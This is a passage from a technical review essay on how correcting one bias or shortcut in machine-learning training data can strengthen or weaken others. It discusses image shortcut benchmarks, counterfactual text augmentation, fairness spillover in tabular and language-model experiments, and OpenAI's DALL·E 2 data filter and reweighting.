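Just Train Twice shows that a developer can correct the wrong shortcut without noticing, because the model's mistakes determine which shortcut is corrected. After one pass through the data, an ordinary model's answers match the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. Its mistakes are therefore mostly on pictures with misleading backgrounds, and giving those pictures more weight reduces the model's reliance on the background. After a second pass, both figures are about 71%, and the same procedure reduces reliance on the object but increases reliance on the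 background.

### Watermarks and cardboard boxes

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. ImageNet is a widely used collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a faint watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set, used for testing, has one. To see whether models use the watermark, they printed a similar one across every validation picture. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and it often mistook birds and other subjects for cartons, while its accuracy on real cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

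Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the models in the main comparison. Versions of CLIP, which learn from pictures and captions collected from the web, lost only 4 or 5 points, but their accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16 points. One of the web collections used to train CLIP also contains watermarked cartons, so a larger dataset had not removed the pattern.

ImageNet models rely on texture and background as well as watermarks. Li and colleagues tried a data edit for each: adding random watermarks, repainting pictures in other styles to change the texture, and pasting objects onto new backgrounds. In these tests they retrained only the network's last layer, which turns the features detected by earlier layers into an answer.

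| Data edit | Accuracy lost to watermark | Gain on cartons from watermark | Accuracy lost to changed texture | Accuracy lost to changed background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Random watermarks | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Changed textures | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Changed backgrounds | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| All three, one last layer | 6.7 | 18 | 66.8 | 5.1 |
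| All three, Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Each single edit reduced reliance on the shortcut it targeted, but the evidence that it strengthened another is weak. The validation set has only 50 pictures of cartons, so a rise from 30 to 36 points is a difference of three pictures, and most of the other increases are half a point or less. Strengthening another shortcut is still plausible, because repainting a picture often leaves the watermark legible and sometimes makes it stand out more, and a new background doesn't remove a watermark printed across the object.

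### Treating several shortcuts together

Li and colleagues' own remedy, the Last Layer Ensemble, combines data edits for every known shortcut with a change to the model. The network has one shared body and several last layers, each trained on one kind of picture, such as unedited pictures, pictures with a new background or pictures with a new texture. Another classifier estimates which kind of picture the network has been given and weights the last layers' predictions accordingly. This is meant to keep the edits from interfering with one another, as when repainting makes a watermark more visible.

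When both shortcuts were misleading, this reduced the drop on UrbanCars from 69.2 points to 5.9. On ImageNet, it left no measured shortcut stronger than before. Much of the benefit on ImageNet seems to come from editing for all three shortcuts, because a single last layer trained on all the edited pictures also improved on every measure in the table and did slightly better than the ensemble on a second test of texture. The developer has to know which kinds of shortcut exist but does not need to label them in each picture.

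Alavi repeated the UrbanCars test in 2026. Its pictures are collages, so a program can swap their parts exactly. Exact edits to both the background and the object raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%, while edits made by an image generator raised it to only 72.0%. Across the datasets with generated edits, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed the automatic check had changed the background. In Alavi's bird photographs, when only the background was treated, having the wrong kind of bird in 5% of the edited pictures lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

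Alavi also tested whether treating some shortcuts teaches a model to ignore shortcuts in general. Alavi planted eight shortcuts in pictures of cats and dogs, then treated four of them. The treatment lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points on groups of pictures where only untreated shortcuts were misleading. Of 15 such groups, 11 got significantly worse and none got better.

Other recent comparisons also find UrbanCars hard for methods designed around one bias. *VB-Mitigator* (2025) reports poor results on UrbanCars for three such methods. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026), every method that used a language model to choose which attribute to treat did worse than an untreated classifier on all four measures. The methods in that second paper are post-hoc interventions, not data edits.

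### Measuring several biases at once

A developer who treats several biases needs a measure that covers them all. *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, presented by Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi at the 2025 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, introduces a new method and a new measure. The method changes how the model is trained but leaves the data unchanged. It trains a separate network to recognise each known bias, then adds what these networks detect to the input of the main model's last layer. It later penalises the main model for remaining sensitive to the same patterns, and leaves the separate networks out of the finished model.

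Their measure, Scaled Bias Amplification, compares a model's answers with the truth on the test data. For each attribute, such as lipstick, and each group, such as men, the calculation is:

|predicted share of the group − actual share of the group| / √(number of test items with the attribute)

The score is the average over all groups and attributes. For example, if 5 of 100 people wearing lipstick are men and the model labels only 2 of the 100 as men, the gap is 3 percentage points, which counts as 3 / √100 = 0.3. Dividing by the square root gives rare attributes more weight without letting them dominate the score.

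An older measure of bias compares the model's answers with the training data, which gives misleading results when the test data have a different mix. Dwivedi and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits whose ink and background colours matched the digit 99% of the time in training. Their method raised accuracy from 25.5% to 74.6% on test data without this bias, but the model's bias score on the older measure rose from 14.5 to 26.7. On the new measure, the score fell from 1.07 to 0.32.

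The new measure can also worsen when accuracy improves. In one test, models identified gender in celebrity photographs, with lipstick and heavy make-up as shortcuts. An earlier method called BAdd raised accuracy on people who did not fit the make-up pattern from 84.7% to 91.0%, but the amplification score rose from 0.37 to 1.39. This can happen because opposite errors cancel out in the score. A model that mislabels ten men as women and ten women as men scores zero, whereas one that mislabels only five men does not. Dwivedi and colleagues' method reached 92.0% and 0.35, so it improved accuracy but barely changed amplification. It needs labels for every bias it treats, and since it treats them all together, these results don't show what happens to a bias that a developer leaves out.

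### Edited sentences

In one form of counterfactual augmentation for text, human editors change a sentence just enough to reverse its correct label, hoping that a model trained on both versions will learn what makes the difference. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton reported in 2019 that training on such edits helped models handle text from new sources, but *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that the edited examples helped no more than the same number of ordinary ones and could make models less robust on difficult cases.

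Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tried to explain why the results differed. One of their datasets was SNLI, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Sentences with "not" or "no" are often contradictions, and models use this as a shortcut. The edited examples strengthened the pattern, because adding a negation is an easy way to make a true sentence false. Joshi and He then tested models on sentences that contain a negation but are not contradictions. Models trained with the edits scored 49.6% on one such set and 55.7% on another, while models trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 57.5% and 63.3%. These are averages over five runs, and the differences are probably too large to be explained by variation between runs.

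The edits also strengthened another pattern in the data, in which the second sentence of a pair tends to follow from the first when it repeats most of the first sentence's words. But models trained with and without the edits both scored below 10% on cases designed to defeat that shortcut, so there is no evidence that the stronger pattern affected the models.

Joshi and He found that edited data can also lead models to neglect useful clues. For example, if the first sentence describes two children eating pizza, an editor can make "the two children are eating" false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If editors always change the verb, a model may learn to check verbs and neglect numbers. To test this, Joshi and He trained models on one kind of edit at a time, using 1,400 examples in each case. Models trained on inserted words scored 67.8% on examples where editors had replaced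 a word, compared with 75.2% for models trained on ordinary data. On negations, the figures were 55.0% and 69.3%.

This harm did not always occur. In a dataset of yes-or-no questions, training on examples with replaced words raised accuracy on examples with changed numbers from 61.0% to 70.8%. Accuracy on a different dataset also rose when Joshi and He included more kinds of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed.

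### Sexism and hate-speech detectors

A similar edit can make a content filter flag harmless posts about the people it should protect. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, trained sexism and hate speech detectors with and without edited posts. In the sexism training data, they replaced half of the harmless posts with sexist posts that editors had rewritten to be harmless. In the hate speech training data, about half of all posts were edited versions, some hateful and some not. They tested the detectors on posts mentioning gender or other identities, taken from other sources. The results below are for BERT, a language model from 2018.

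| Detector and test | False alarms, original data | False alarms, with edits | Missed cases, original data | Missed cases, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, real posts | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Hate speech, real posts | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Sexism, constructed cases | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, constructed cases | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

The edits made the detectors miss less abuse, but in three of the four tests they also caused more false alarms. A detector that flags more of everything would produce the same pattern, so these two rates alone do not prove that the detectors had learned to treat identity words as signs of abuse.

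Sen and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing different kinds of edits. If editors mostly make sexist posts harmless by removing or replacing a gendered word, a model can learn to treat gendered words as a sign of sexism. The researchers trained some models only on edits to gender or identity words and others on edits such as added negations. The models trained only on gender or identity edits tended to produce the most false alarms, especially on the constructed cases. Training on both kinds of edits reduced false alarms for hate speech without lowering overall performance.

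The exception in the last row suggests that the content of the edits matters. The detector trained without edits often flagged statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", and the one trained with edits classified these more accurately. Most of the hate-speech edits changed emotionally charged words, which may have taught the model to distinguish praise from abuse.

These text models are far smaller than current chatbots, which developers now train in other ways. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a related effect in a more recent language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it to produce answers that a second model scores highly, and added a penalty for length because such training often makes answers long-winded. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and made more errors on open-ended factual questions.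 The same training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. The penalty alters the reward rather than the data, but the result shows that treating one bias can worsen another behaviour in a modern language model. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in this kind of training, and none reported enough evidence to tell whether a bias had disappeared or moved.

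### How strong are real shortcuts?

The planted shortcuts may be unrealistically strong. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separates two properties of a biased dataset. The magnitude of a bias is how much a feature, such as a skateboard in the picture, changes the likely answer. The prevalence is the share of items that contain any feature whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold. In standard test sets the prevalence is 1, so every item contains a strongly biased feature. The same is true of UrbanCars, where every picture has a background and an object that each match the answer 95% of the time.

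Real data can differ greatly. At the same threshold, prevalence was 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of web photographs, and 0.15 for race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a set of records from a program that estimates whether offenders will reoffend. An edit can do less of this kind of damage if few items contain a second strong shortcut. The 36-point drop on UrbanCars is good evidence that balancing one shortcut can increase reliance on another, but it is not an estimate of the harm in ordinary data.

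Treating a weaker bias can still be risky. Kuang and colleagues tested Learning from Failure, which trains a helper model to pick up easy patterns and then gives more weight to the examples the helper gets wrong. They used coloured digits and varied how strongly and how often colour went with the answer. The first three rows give accuracy on digits whose colour conflicts with the pattern, and the last row gives overall accuracy.

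| Colour bias in the training data | No treatment | Learning from Failure | With Kuang and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and widespread | 48.5% | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Strong but rare | 85.2% | 58.0% | 90.6% |
| Weak and rare | 91.1% | 68.4% | 91.0% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |

The method helped only where the bias was strong and widespread. In the other cases, the helper model learned to recognise the digits themselves, so the method gave little weight to good examples. The correction scrambles the pictures before they are given to the helper, so that it can learn colours but not shapes. This removed nearly all the harm, but the treated model was still no better than an untreated one on the weakly biased and unbiased digits. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) similarly found that treatment had limited benefits when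 a shortcut was only moderately reliable and clearer benefits when it was strong.

The ImageNet watermark is a partial answer to the objection, since it arose in data that researchers had used for years without noticing it. It is also a good example of a strong but rare bias, because it is associated with one class in a thousand. Accuracy fell by 26.7 points only when Li and colleagues put a watermark on every picture, and a model would lose far less if few of the pictures it was used on had watermarks.

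## Fairness experiments that also measure the untargeted groups

Most fairness experiments use real people's records, comments and biographies rather than planted shortcuts, whose strength the researcher chooses. Researchers try to reduce a model's bias on one attribute, such as sex, and then measure its bias on others, such as race or age. The results give a better idea of how often bias spillover occurs in ordinary data, and in which direction.

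### Records about people

Chen and colleagues found that fairness on the untargeted attribute declined in 57.5% of cases on average and in up to 88.3%, but only three of the 11 methods behind these figures edit the data.

Chen and colleagues trained models on five datasets to predict, for example, whether someone earns more than $50,000, will reoffend or will default on a payment. Each dataset records sex and either race or age. They applied each bias-reducing method to one of these attributes at a time, using four kinds of model and three measures of unfairness, which gives 120 cases per method.

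One of the three data edits is the reweighting method of Kamiran and Calders. Another, the Disparate Impact Remover, adjusts feature values to make the data fairer while keeping everyone's rank within their own group. The third, Fair-SMOTE, generates artificial records to balance the groups and outcomes, and deletes ambiguous records.

| Method | Cases where fairness on the untargeted attribute fell | Cases where it fell with a large effect | Change in accuracy |
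|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 49.2% | 2.5% | −0.2% |
| Disparate Impact Remover | 54.2% | 1.7% | −0.5% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 88.3% | 63.3% | −5.4% |
| Average of all 11 methods | 57.5% | 29.1% | −2.1% |

The 57.5% includes every decline in average fairness, however small. A method that had no effect on the untargeted attribute would still show a decline in about half of the cases by chance, and the results for reweighting and the Disparate Impact Remover are close to that rate. Fair-SMOTE did much worse. How often data edits cause this kind of harm therefore depends heavily on the edit.

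An effect is "large" here if a randomly chosen treated run is less fair than a randomly chosen untreated run at least 71% of the time. Even a small decline in fairness can meet this standard if it appears in nearly every run, so the 63.3% for Fair-SMOTE doesn't measure how much the gaps widened.

Chen and colleagues suggest that Fair-SMOTE does harm because balancing the records on one attribute can make them less balanced on another. This is plausible, and the same thing happened to age in the invented biographies, but Chen and colleagues did not test it separately. Fair-SMOTE also reduced accuracy far more than the other two edits did, so it changed the models in other ways too.

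They tested whether the relationship between the two attributes matters. If everyone in the advantaged group for sex also belonged to the advantaged group for race, treating one attribute would also treat the other. They therefore expected less harm where the attributes were more positively correlated, and they found this pattern across the ten tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.64. In the credit-default records, which had the most negative correlation between attributes, fairness on the untargeted attribute fell in 84.1% of cases after treatment for sex and 76.5% after treatment for age.

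This can only be part of the explanation. All the correlations between attributes were tiny, from −0.07 to 0.10, and the ten tasks come from only five sets of records. Two sets of medical records had almost identical correlations, but fairness on the untargeted attribute fell in about 69% of cases in one and 50% in the other.

### Training chatbots on gender questions

Paraschou and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, three language models. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions covering nine attributes. Half of the questions are ambiguous, like the one about the two preschool teachers. The other half add facts that determine the answer, for example that the male teacher has more experience and the female teacher has bad reviews.

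The researchers treated 864 gender questions about transgender people as a separate attribute. They kept 961 of the remaining gender questions for testing and used 3,847 for training. Pairing each training question's right option with each of its two wrong ones produced 7,694 preference pairs. They trained each model on these pairs once.

Average accuracy rose by 14.5 points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen. On ambiguous questions alone, the gains were 2.8, 3.7 and 2.9 points. But these averages include the gender questions, even those used in training. Without them, the average gains on ambiguous questions fall to 1.1, 0.3 and 2.1 points. The table gives the change for each attribute, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

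| Change in accuracy on ambiguous questions (points) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, test questions | +10.8* | +19.8* | +0.6 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0* | −14.3* | −2.4* |
| Sexual orientation | −0.2 | −5.6* | −0.2 |
| Disability | +2.2* | −4.0* | +4.2* |
| Socioeconomic status | +0.9 | −0.8 | +1.2* |
| Religion | +0.9 | +2.4 | +2.8* |
| Transgender identity | +4.4* | +3.9 | +0.7 |
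| Nationality | +4.2* | +3.3* | +3.1* |
| Age | +1.9* | +6.4* | +8.4* |
| Race | +6.6* | +11.6* | +1.5* |
| Average of the nine untargeted attributes | +1.1 | +0.3 | +2.1 |

(Two of Qwen's published starting scores, for transgender identity and sexual orientation, conflict with the paper's other tables. The changes above use starting scores recalculated from those tables.)

The strongest evidence of harmful spillover is the drop in accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, from 88.8% to 77.8% in Mistral, from 57.6% to 43.3% in Llama and from 88.1% to 85.7% in Qwen. There are 788 of these questions, so Llama gave about 113 fewer correct answers and Qwen 19 fewer. All three declines are too large to explain by chance, even allowing for the number of attributes tested. But most of the other significant changes were improvements, especially for race, age and nationality.

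Part of the loss may have occurred because the models became more willing to name a person on appearance questions, even when the text doesn't contain enough facts to decide. In half of the training pairs, the better answer was that nobody can know, but in a quarter of them that was the worse answer because the text did contain enough facts. This willingness would also help on appearance questions that the text does answer, where accuracy rose by 25.1 points in Mistral, 20.3 in Llama and 8.8 in Qwen.

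Naming someone without evidence is a fault, but a different one from prejudice. Paraschou and colleagues recorded only whether each answer was right, so their results don't show whether the new wrong answers followed stereotypes about appearance or picked people more or less at random.

Accuracy on appearance rose on one half of the questions and fell on the other, and combined accuracy rose because the gain was larger than the loss. The paper compares this pattern to Simpson's paradox, but in Simpson's paradox a trend found within every subgroup reverses in the combined data, which did not happen here.

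Before training, Mistral gave no readable answer to about 8% of the questions, but its formatting improved afterwards. The published accuracy figures leave out unreadable answers, so the improvement does not raise those figures directly. Better formatting also does not explain the loss of accuracy on the ambiguous appearance questions, where the number of right answers fell from 672 to 612. If unreadable answers count as wrong, the loss is 7.6 points instead of 11.0.

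The larger weakness is the lack of a control, which would have been a copy of each model trained on similar pairs unrelated to gender. A control matters here because the training and test questions came from the same collection and had almost the same format.

### Comparisons that cannot isolate the edit

This weakness is common. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) notes that several studies trained an existing model further on debiased text and compared it only with the original model. The paper's own experiment adds a control model trained on a similar amount of unedited text from the same source, but it targets and measures only gender bias.

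An even weaker design compares two datasets that have no common origin. *Confounds and Complex Bias Interplay from Human Bias Mitigation* (Bennion, 2024) compared OccuQuest, a set of training examples balanced across occupations, with Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions. OccuQuest scored higher for gender bias (0.318 against 0.244) and age bias (0.091 against 0.004), and lower for racial bias (0.203 against 0.360). Bennion suggests that balancing the occupations may have caused these differences.

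However, OccuQuest is not an edited version of Alpaca, so the differences could come from anything in how the two datasets were built. The comparison includes no measurement of OccuQuest before balancing and no model trained on either dataset. The published code also appears to mistakenly score the column names, such as "instruction", instead of the text in the columns. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about what the balancing did.

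### Changes to finished models

The post-hoc interventions that Chand and colleagues tested significantly improved the overall score on the targeted attribute in only 20.6% of the experiments, while the score on untargeted attributes worsened in 31.5% of measurements.

The overall score comes from StereoSet, a test that offers a model a stereotyped sentence, an anti-stereotyped one and an irrelevant one:

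overall score = coherence × min(s, 100 − s) / 50

Coherence is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers at least one of the two meaningful sentences to the irrelevant one. The value s is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. A model with a coherence of 90 and an s of 60 scores 72. If its coherence falls to 80 with s unchanged, it scores 64.

General damage to the model may account for some of the apparent spillover. Treating bias about professions lowered the average score on professions by 3.2 points, and treating racial bias lowered the average score on race by 1.7 points and on professions by 3.2. The preference for stereotypes on the targeted attribute fell in 72.5% of runs when Chand and colleagues edited the model's weights, but in only 35% when they subtracted a bias direction at a single layer. Little can be learned about the side effects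 of successful treatment from runs in which the treatment failed, but a plot of all the runs includes many in which stereotyping fell on the targeted attribute and rose on another.

The results for religion need particular caution because the test had only 78 items on it, compared with 976 on race. With so few items, a stereotype score near 50 has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Comparing the same items before and after an intervention reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but a few changed answers can still look like a large effect. Chand and colleagues report both their largest improvements and their largest declines on religion. They suggest that religion is hard for models to separate from other attributes, but acknowledge that the small number of items may have exaggerated the spillover.

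*Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a way to change what an image generator draws without retraining it. Almost all the nurses in the original pictures were women. After debiasing for gender, only 13% were women, a clear overcorrection. The share of elderly nurses also rose from almost none to 33.5%. The paper counts this as greater diversity, but someone who wanted to change only the gender balance might not want it.

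*BiasIG* (2026) found that adding "South Asian" to a prompt for a picture of a tennis player had the unwanted effect of producing mostly men, while the gender balance held for other racial groups. The suggested reason is that the training data contain few pictures of South Asian sportswomen. Editing a prompt doesn't change those data, so neither result shows what would happen if a developer edited the training pictures.

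### When other biases shrink too

Spillover can also be beneficial. In *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP*, Cheng, Ge and Liu (2022) used about 404,000 online comments to train models to detect toxicity. They targeted one attribute at a time, penalising the model during training if its error rates differed between groups. Their measure of bias adds up how far each group's false-alarm and missed-case rates are from the overall rates, so lower is better.

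| Attribute treated | Gender bias | Racial bias | Religious bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 66.0 | 41.2 |
| Gender | 5.5 | 47.8 | 26.5 |
| Race | 7.8 | 39.6 | 35.0 |
| Religion | 11.3 | 66.5 | 26.4 |

Treating gender reduced religious bias almost as much as treating religion did, and it also reduced racial bias by more than a quarter. Treating race also reduced gender and religious bias. But treating religion made gender and racial bias slightly worse, so the benefits are not always mutual.

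One possible reason for the benefits is that comments often mention several groups. Many of the comments that teach a model not to treat "women" as a sign of abuse may also mention race or religion. All three treated models were also about four points more accurate than the untreated one, so they may have made fewer errors about every group. Higher accuracy can't be the full explanation, because the model treated for religion was just as accurate as the others but did not become fairer on gender or race.

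That experiment changed the training procedure and left the comments unchanged. A more recent one, in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a data edit. The researchers generated sentences that differ only in the group they mention, then trained existing models to make the same predictions for all of them. They applied this training to gender and race in five small English and French models and tested for bias on seven other attributes. The score is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its counterpart, so 50 means no overall preference.

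Of the 35 scores on untargeted attributes, 26 improved by moving closer to 50 and nine worsened by moving further away. In BERT, the score for socioeconomic status improved from 59.9 to 54.1, but the score for age worsened from 55.2 to 63.2. In the French model CamemBERT, the score for disability worsened from 62.1 to 77.3. Lan and colleagues emphasise the improvements and conclude that different social biases are probably linked inside the models.

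Distance from 50 can also hide overcorrection. CamemBERT's score for nationality changed from 62.5 to 37.9, which counts as an improvement because it is slightly closer to 50, but the model now has a bias of nearly the same size in the opposite direction. Of the 35 untargeted scores, 12 crossed 50. Even CamemBERT's score for race, which Lan and colleagues did target, went from 53.0 to 41.7 and ended up further from 50.

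Some of these changes are probably noise. The English test has only 60 pairs of sentences about disability, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points for a score near 50. Like the experiment by Paraschou and colleagues, this one lacks a copy of each model that received the same amount of training on unrelated sentences. Still, most of the untargeted scores improved, which is useful evidence against the idea that fixing one bias usually worsens others.

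### Two measures of the same bias

An edit can also improve one measure of gender bias and worsen another. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) compares two kinds of measure. A statistical measure compares a model's results on real texts about women with those on real texts about men. A causal measure tests whether the model's answer changes when the gendered words in each text are swapped.

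In the first experiment, models learned to guess people's occupations from nearly 400,000 online biographies. Counterfactual augmentation reduced the causal gap to almost zero for all 28 occupations but did not significantly reduce the statistical gap. Reweighting and undersampling (deleting examples from the larger group) reduced both gaps, but reduced the causal gap less than augmentation did.

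A simpler model that only counts words helps explain the difference. When Chen, Ji and Evans gave every gendered word a weight of zero, swapping those words could no longer change the model's prediction, so the causal gap disappeared. A statistical gap remained for most occupations because the biographies of men and women also differ in the rest of their vocabulary. Augmentation that swaps only listed words leaves those differences in place.

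In a second task, detecting toxic comments, the edits made some gaps worse. The table gives the percentage of toxic comments about women that the model caught minus the percentage for toxic comments about men. A negative number means the model caught a higher percentage of the toxic comments about men. Each figure is an average over five runs of BERT.

| Data edit | Gap on real comments (points) | Gap when gendered words are swapped (points) |
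|---|---|---|
| None | −2.8 | +2.3 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | −2.6 | +0.4 |
| Oversampling (adding examples from smaller groups) | +2.2 | +5.2 |
| Undersampling | +1.6 | +4.6 |
| Reweighting | +2.1 | +4.9 |
| Undersampling and augmentation | −1.7 | +0.1 |
| Reweighting and augmentation | +0.6 | +1.1 |

Oversampling, undersampling and reweighting all reversed the gap on real comments and roughly doubled it on swapped ones. For oversampling, the reversal is clearly larger than the variation between runs, so it is one of the better examples of a data edit overcorrecting. The reversed gap is slightly smaller than the original, so a developer who checked only its size would see a modest improvement.

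The first row of the table suggests why these edits did harm. Before any edit, the model caught fewer toxic comments about women in the real data, but it was more likely to catch a comment when the words were changed to make it about a woman. Because these two gaps were in opposite directions, an edit that makes the model more likely to flag comments about women will shrink the first and widen the second.

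Combining augmentation with one of the other edits gave better results overall. Undersampling with augmentation made both gaps smaller than in the untreated model, and neither gap changed direction. However, the gap on real comments varied by almost two points between runs, so the improvement there is uncertain. Reweighting with augmentation brought both gaps to about one point or less.

### Treating more than one attribute

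These results are a reason to treat all the attributes a developer cares about, and in the experiments with records this was often possible with little loss of accuracy. When Chen and colleagues treated both attributes together, the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated subgroups narrowed in 90.0% of cases with reweighting, 68.3% with the Disparate Impact Remover and 56.7% with Fair-SMOTE. Reweighting reduced accuracy by 0.2% whether they treated one attribute or two.

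They treated both attributes in a single step because one treatment can undo another. If a developer calculates weights to balance sex and then new ones to balance race, the new weights may no longer balance sex. Cheng and colleagues found a related problem when they removed bias directions from finished word embeddings. They used a score that rises as bias falls. Treating race alone raised the score for race from 0.892 to 0.925. Treating gender first and then race left it at 0.892, while treating both together raised it to 0.924.

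Cheng and colleagues also recommend joint treatment for their toxicity detector, but on weaker evidence. They measured the jointly treated models with a different formula from the one for models treated on a single attribute, so the lower totals for joint treatment may partly reflect that difference.

Editing text to reduce bias on several attributes is difficult because some attributes are much harder to swap than gender. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* reports a test of ordinary word-swapping in which one person checked 100 sentences for each attribute. The program correctly decided what to swap in 40% of the sentences for gender, 23% for age and 6% for religion. Changing "she" to "he" in a sentence about an engineer reviewing code usually leaves it natural and true, but writers seldom mention someone's age or religion unless it matters to what they are saying, so changing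 it can make the sentence unnatural or false.

A more careful version of swapping used a language model to choose the new words and check the result. The share of correct decisions rose to 77% for gender, 78% for age and 46% for religion. But this version rejected so many swaps that it changed only 2% of sentences about age and 6% of those about religion. It reduced the imbalance between groups by 63% for gender, 6% for age and 7% for religion. Ordinary swapping had reduced the age imbalance by 85%, but mostly through bad edits.

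## Comparisons of filtered and unfiltered training sets

Developers often filter training data instead of rewriting it, because rewriting text well is difficult and a large model's training set can contain hundreds of millions of web pages or pictures. Counting what a filter removed is easy, but showing that the filter changed the model requires training an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data, which takes a lot of compute.

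Most of the filters that researchers have studied target violence, pornography or toxic language, such as insults, slurs and threats, and reducing bias was not their main purpose. These studies are still relevant because a filter for prejudiced text would use similar word lists and classifiers and could make similar mistakes. Their results are less useful for estimating how often a bias-reducing filter does harm.

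### The DALL·E 2 filter

The best-known case is DALL·E 2, which generates images from text. In 2022, OpenAI described how it had removed violent and sexual images from the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train it. OpenAI set its classifiers to miss as few of these images as possible, accepting many false alarms, because adding knowledge to a model later is easier than removing it. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's content policy.

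To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of another image generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit content, as intended. But when OpenAI asked for pictures of "a ceo", the unfiltered model's images showed more men than women, and the filtered model's images showed almost only men.

This is direct evidence that a filter can change how a model depicts people. The evidence is limited, though, because OpenAI does not report how many pictures it examined, what share showed women, or whether it repeated the training.

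OpenAI then counted words in the captions. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would now make up about 48% of their combined uses, a small shift compared with the change in the pictures of CEOs. The filters may have removed an unusually large share of the pictures that would have taught the model what a female CEO looks like, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance. The caption counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

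OpenAI suspected two causes for the loss of women from the filtered data. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfectly accurate filter would remove more women. The classifiers may also have been biased, flagging harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men, which a better classifier would fix. OpenAI did not measure how much each cause contributed, but someone could do so by checking a sample of the removed pictures by hand.

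### Repairing the imbalance with weights

OpenAI used a form of reweighting to correct for the filter's effects. In its example, a dataset has 100 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, and a filter removes 50 of the cats and 75 of the dogs. The remaining data are two-thirds cats, so a model trained on them will probably generate too many cats. Counting each remaining dog picture twice restores the balance.

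With real pictures, a developer doesn't know in advance which kinds the filter has made too rare. OpenAI therefore calculated the weights automatically:

1. It drew equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered datasets.
2. It trained a classifier to estimate which of the two datasets a picture came from.
3. It divided the estimated probability of "unfiltered" by that of "filtered" and used the result as the picture's weight.

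If the classifier gives a picture a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data, the probability that it comes from the filtered data is 0.2, and its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Such pictures are four times as common in the unfiltered data, so each one that remains counts four times.

The method gives the right answer for the pets. Dogs make up half of the unfiltered data and a third of the filtered data, so a classifier that recognises only the species gives each dog picture a weight of (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5. Cats make up half of the unfiltered data and two-thirds of the filtered data, so each cat picture gets a weight of 0.75, half that of a dog picture.

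OpenAI used a weak classifier because one that was too powerful might learn the filter's exact rule. In the pet example, a classifier that had learned the rule would identify all 75 remaining pictures as ones that pass the filter. Each of them makes up 1/200 of the unfiltered data and 1/75 of the filtered data, so every cat and dog would get the same weight, 0.375, and the imbalance would remain. A weak classifier detects only broad categories, which are what the weights need to correct.

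OpenAI trained the filtered model further with these weights. The model's pictures then came much closer to those of the unfiltered model on the prompts where OpenAI had found biased results, though OpenAI again gives no figures. In the captions, the weights brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" to within about 1% of their unfiltered levels, one slightly below and the other slightly above. It is unclear which was which, because OpenAI lists the earlier reductions of 14% and 6% in the opposite order from before. The weights also reduced the change for most, but not all, of the other words OpenAI checked. The captions are a partly independent check on the weights because the classifier used only the pictures, but they still describe the data rather than the model's output.

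The repair was meant only to make the filtered model no more biased than the unfiltered one, not to remove bias already in the original data. The unfiltered model drew more male than female CEOs. Weights also can't bring back a kind of picture that the filter has removed completely. If only a few examples remain, they get very large weights, which can create new imbalances, as probably happened when Serrano and colleagues reweighted text.

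For the next version, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This gave it more training data and was meant to reduce the model's bias against generating women. The card gives the same two suspected causes but does not report how much the change helped.

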